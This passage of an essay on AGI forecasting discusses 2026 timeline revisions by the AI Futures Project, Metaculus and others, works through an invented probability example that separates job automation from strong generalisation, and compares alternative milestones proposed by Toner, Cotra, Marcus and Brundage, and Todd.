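Forecasting a single ability is also difficult. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, previously used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete, to predict when programming would be automated. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that it is unclear what length of task would amount to full automation, or whether any length would. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers.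 They subtract 1 from the speed-up factor, estimate how long the result takes to double, and project it forward. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the result is 0.5. Doubling it to 1 means they work twice as fast as without AI, and doubling it again to 2 means three times as fast.

Another route combines both approaches. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" and expect AI that can automate all white-collar work to follow quickly. By their definition, the superhuman researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such AI researchers might discover how to make AI generalise as well as people do. They might also make it very cheap to train a system for each occupation, in which case a thousand occupations could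 be automated at about the same time without any one system generalising strongly. A sudden jump in the share of jobs automated is therefore not enough to establish which route AI has taken.

### A worked example

An example with invented probabilities shows how far the milestone and the ability can come apart. A forecaster gives strong generalisation a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If it does, there is an 80% chance that machines will also reach the job-share milestone by then. If it doesn't, there is a 30% chance that they will reach the milestone anyway, through training on one kind of work after another. Out of 100 possible futures, the forecaster expects:

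| | Milestone reached | Milestone not reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong generalisation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No strong generalisation | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The forecaster's "chance of AGI by 2035" depends on the definition of AGI. It is 55% if AGI means reaching the job-automation milestone, 50% if it means strong generalisation, 40% if it requires both and 65% if either is enough. Four people could publish these four forecasts while disagreeing only about the definition.

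If the milestone is reached, strong generalisation is present in 40 of the 55 remaining futures, so its probability rises from 50% to about 73%. The rise is substantial but leaves a chance of about 27% that the machines reached the milestone through breadth alone. If 2035 passes without the milestone, the probability of strong generalisation falls to 10 in 45, or about 22%.

The strength of this evidence depends mostly on the 30%. Patel argued that a predefined set of skills is not enough to automate even one job, and someone who found this convincing might replace the 30% with 5%. Reaching the milestone would then raise the probability of strong generalisation to 94%. Someone who agreed with Marcus that companies could replace jobs one by one might choose 60%, and reaching the milestone would then raise the probability to only 57%. Whether a job-share milestone is a good test of general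 intelligence therefore depends on how hard it is to reach without general intelligence.

Evidence about generalisation also has a limited effect on the job forecast. If the forecaster raised the chance of strong generalisation from 50% to 70% after seeing new test results, the chance of the milestone would rise from 55% to 65%. Each percentage point adds only half a point because the milestone could be reached without strong generalisation and might not be reached even with it.

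### Who changed their forecasts in 2026

Forecasts moved in both directions during 2025, then moved earlier in the first months of 2026. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. Among the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

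Chollet's best-documented revision is to his forecast for a benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. In a Hacker News thread started by the user intenex, a commenter quotes him on GPT-6 Astra's results. When the benchmark came out, he had expected a leading model to master it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. It took six months, "about 2x faster than I anticipated", and he thinks the speed of progress will surprise many people. If developers did prepare for the games, some of the unexpected speed reflects that effort rather than how well models generalise. He also gave no new date for AGI in that statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

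The biggest revision came in November, prompted more by METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress than by games or proofs. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

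This revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2. Several of the group's simpler projections, based on other data, also give dates of late 2027 or mid-2028, but some rely on researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

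Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks they have gone slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also complains that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had already described how fast they were moving. By his account, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, less than a year after arguing that models couldn't learn on the job.

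Metaculus' estimated date for general AI moved from October 2033 to April 2030 in about 13 months. Its forecasters say the date depends partly on AI's ability to apply its training to unseen situations, although the resolution criteria don't test this directly.

These revisions concern different milestones, so a change in one forecast doesn't imply an equal change in the others. Chollet's is about one family of games, the AI Futures Project's is about research and office work, and Metaculus's is about two exams, a conversation and a model car. Mowshowitz lists six meanings of "timelines", including the date when AI takes over AI research and the date when everyone is dead.

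### Milestones that could replace AGI

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in 2026 that people stop forecasting AGI altogether. She compares the term to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but has no definite edge once one is inside it. In her view the best systems are now inside, since they satisfy some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. She recommends naming a particular milestone and explaining what it would change. Her four examples measure very different things:

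| Milestone | Why it would matter, according to Toner | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | It could lead to an explosion in AI capabilities | Performance in one field |
| AI as adaptable as people | It could cause massive, permanent job losses | Strong generalisation |
| AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | It could dispense with people | Breadth, including physical work, and how widely people have deployed AI |
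| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | It should change how people treat AI | Neither breadth nor generalisation |

Only adaptability is directly about an AI learning things it was never taught. Toner gives no test for it, but trying AI on newly created jobs would be a good start.

Ajeya Cotra developed the idea of self-sufficient AI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Her milestone is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought AI might reach this milestone within five years, and more likely than not would within ten.

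In the short term, breadth could be enough for such a population. It would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres, but these are existing jobs, and a different specialised system could do each one. Cotra counts the whole population, so no single system would have to be general. Over the following centuries, the population would face shortages, pollution and disasters that nobody had trained it for, and would need new science to overcome them. Lasting "indefinitely" therefore requires strong generalisation, at least from the population as a whole.

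Reaching the milestone also depends on what people have built, since even capable AI would not be self-sufficient if humans still maintained all the power stations. Cotra regards this as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the production of AI as soon as they can, and people who doubt that have a real disagreement with her about the future. But a missed forecast date could result from either weak AI or slow construction. Nobody can test self-sufficiency decisively, and Cotra expects a period when it will be unclear whether the few remaining human workers are indispensable.

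Marcus and Miles Brundage's ten tasks are easier to check. The two men chose the tasks at the end of 2024 for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The AGI Society notes that they regarded success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Some of the tasks test generalisation by presenting new material in a familiar format. The system has to follow the plot of a new film, answer questions about a new novel, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Others require work of very high quality in a familiar field, such as an Oscar-calibre screenplay or more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. A Nobel-calibre discovery would require both quality and new ideas.

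Requiring success at eight of the ten tasks mixes these abilities together, as the share of jobs does. A system could fail two of the tasks that depend most on unfamiliar material and still pass. With only ten tasks, developers could also prepare for each one, although a newly released film is hard to prepare for. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He wrote this before the long Lean proofs of October and November, which are relevant to the task of turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

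In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, defends a human-level standard while agreeing that it is vague. Both the range of tasks a system can do and its skill at them are continuous, so any line is partly arbitrary. He would draw it where AI matches skilled people across a range of tasks at least as wide as theirs. He compares AI with skilled people because employers don't hire at random. He expects AI below the line to remain a tool that makes workers more productive. He thinks AI above it could act independently, more like an addition to the workforce or even a new species, and that economic growth might then speed up dramatically.

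Todd's milestone mainly measures breadth, but it also requires learning from experience and knowing how confident to be. A reader objects that human ability is a poor standard because it depends on tools and time. A mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and more still with good software. A fair comparison would have to specify what both sides may use, as the harness does for models in ARC-AGI-3.

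For forecasting, Todd prefers several milestones to a single threshold for AGI, such as automating coding, AI research, most remote work, scientific research and the production of AI's own hardware. In early 2026, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029. He adds that the right milestones depend on what the forecaster thinks drives progress. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development should watch the automation of AI research, because other abilities could follow soon after. If they expect progress to come from growing revenue and computing power, they should watch the automation of remote work, which would pay for the next round of training.
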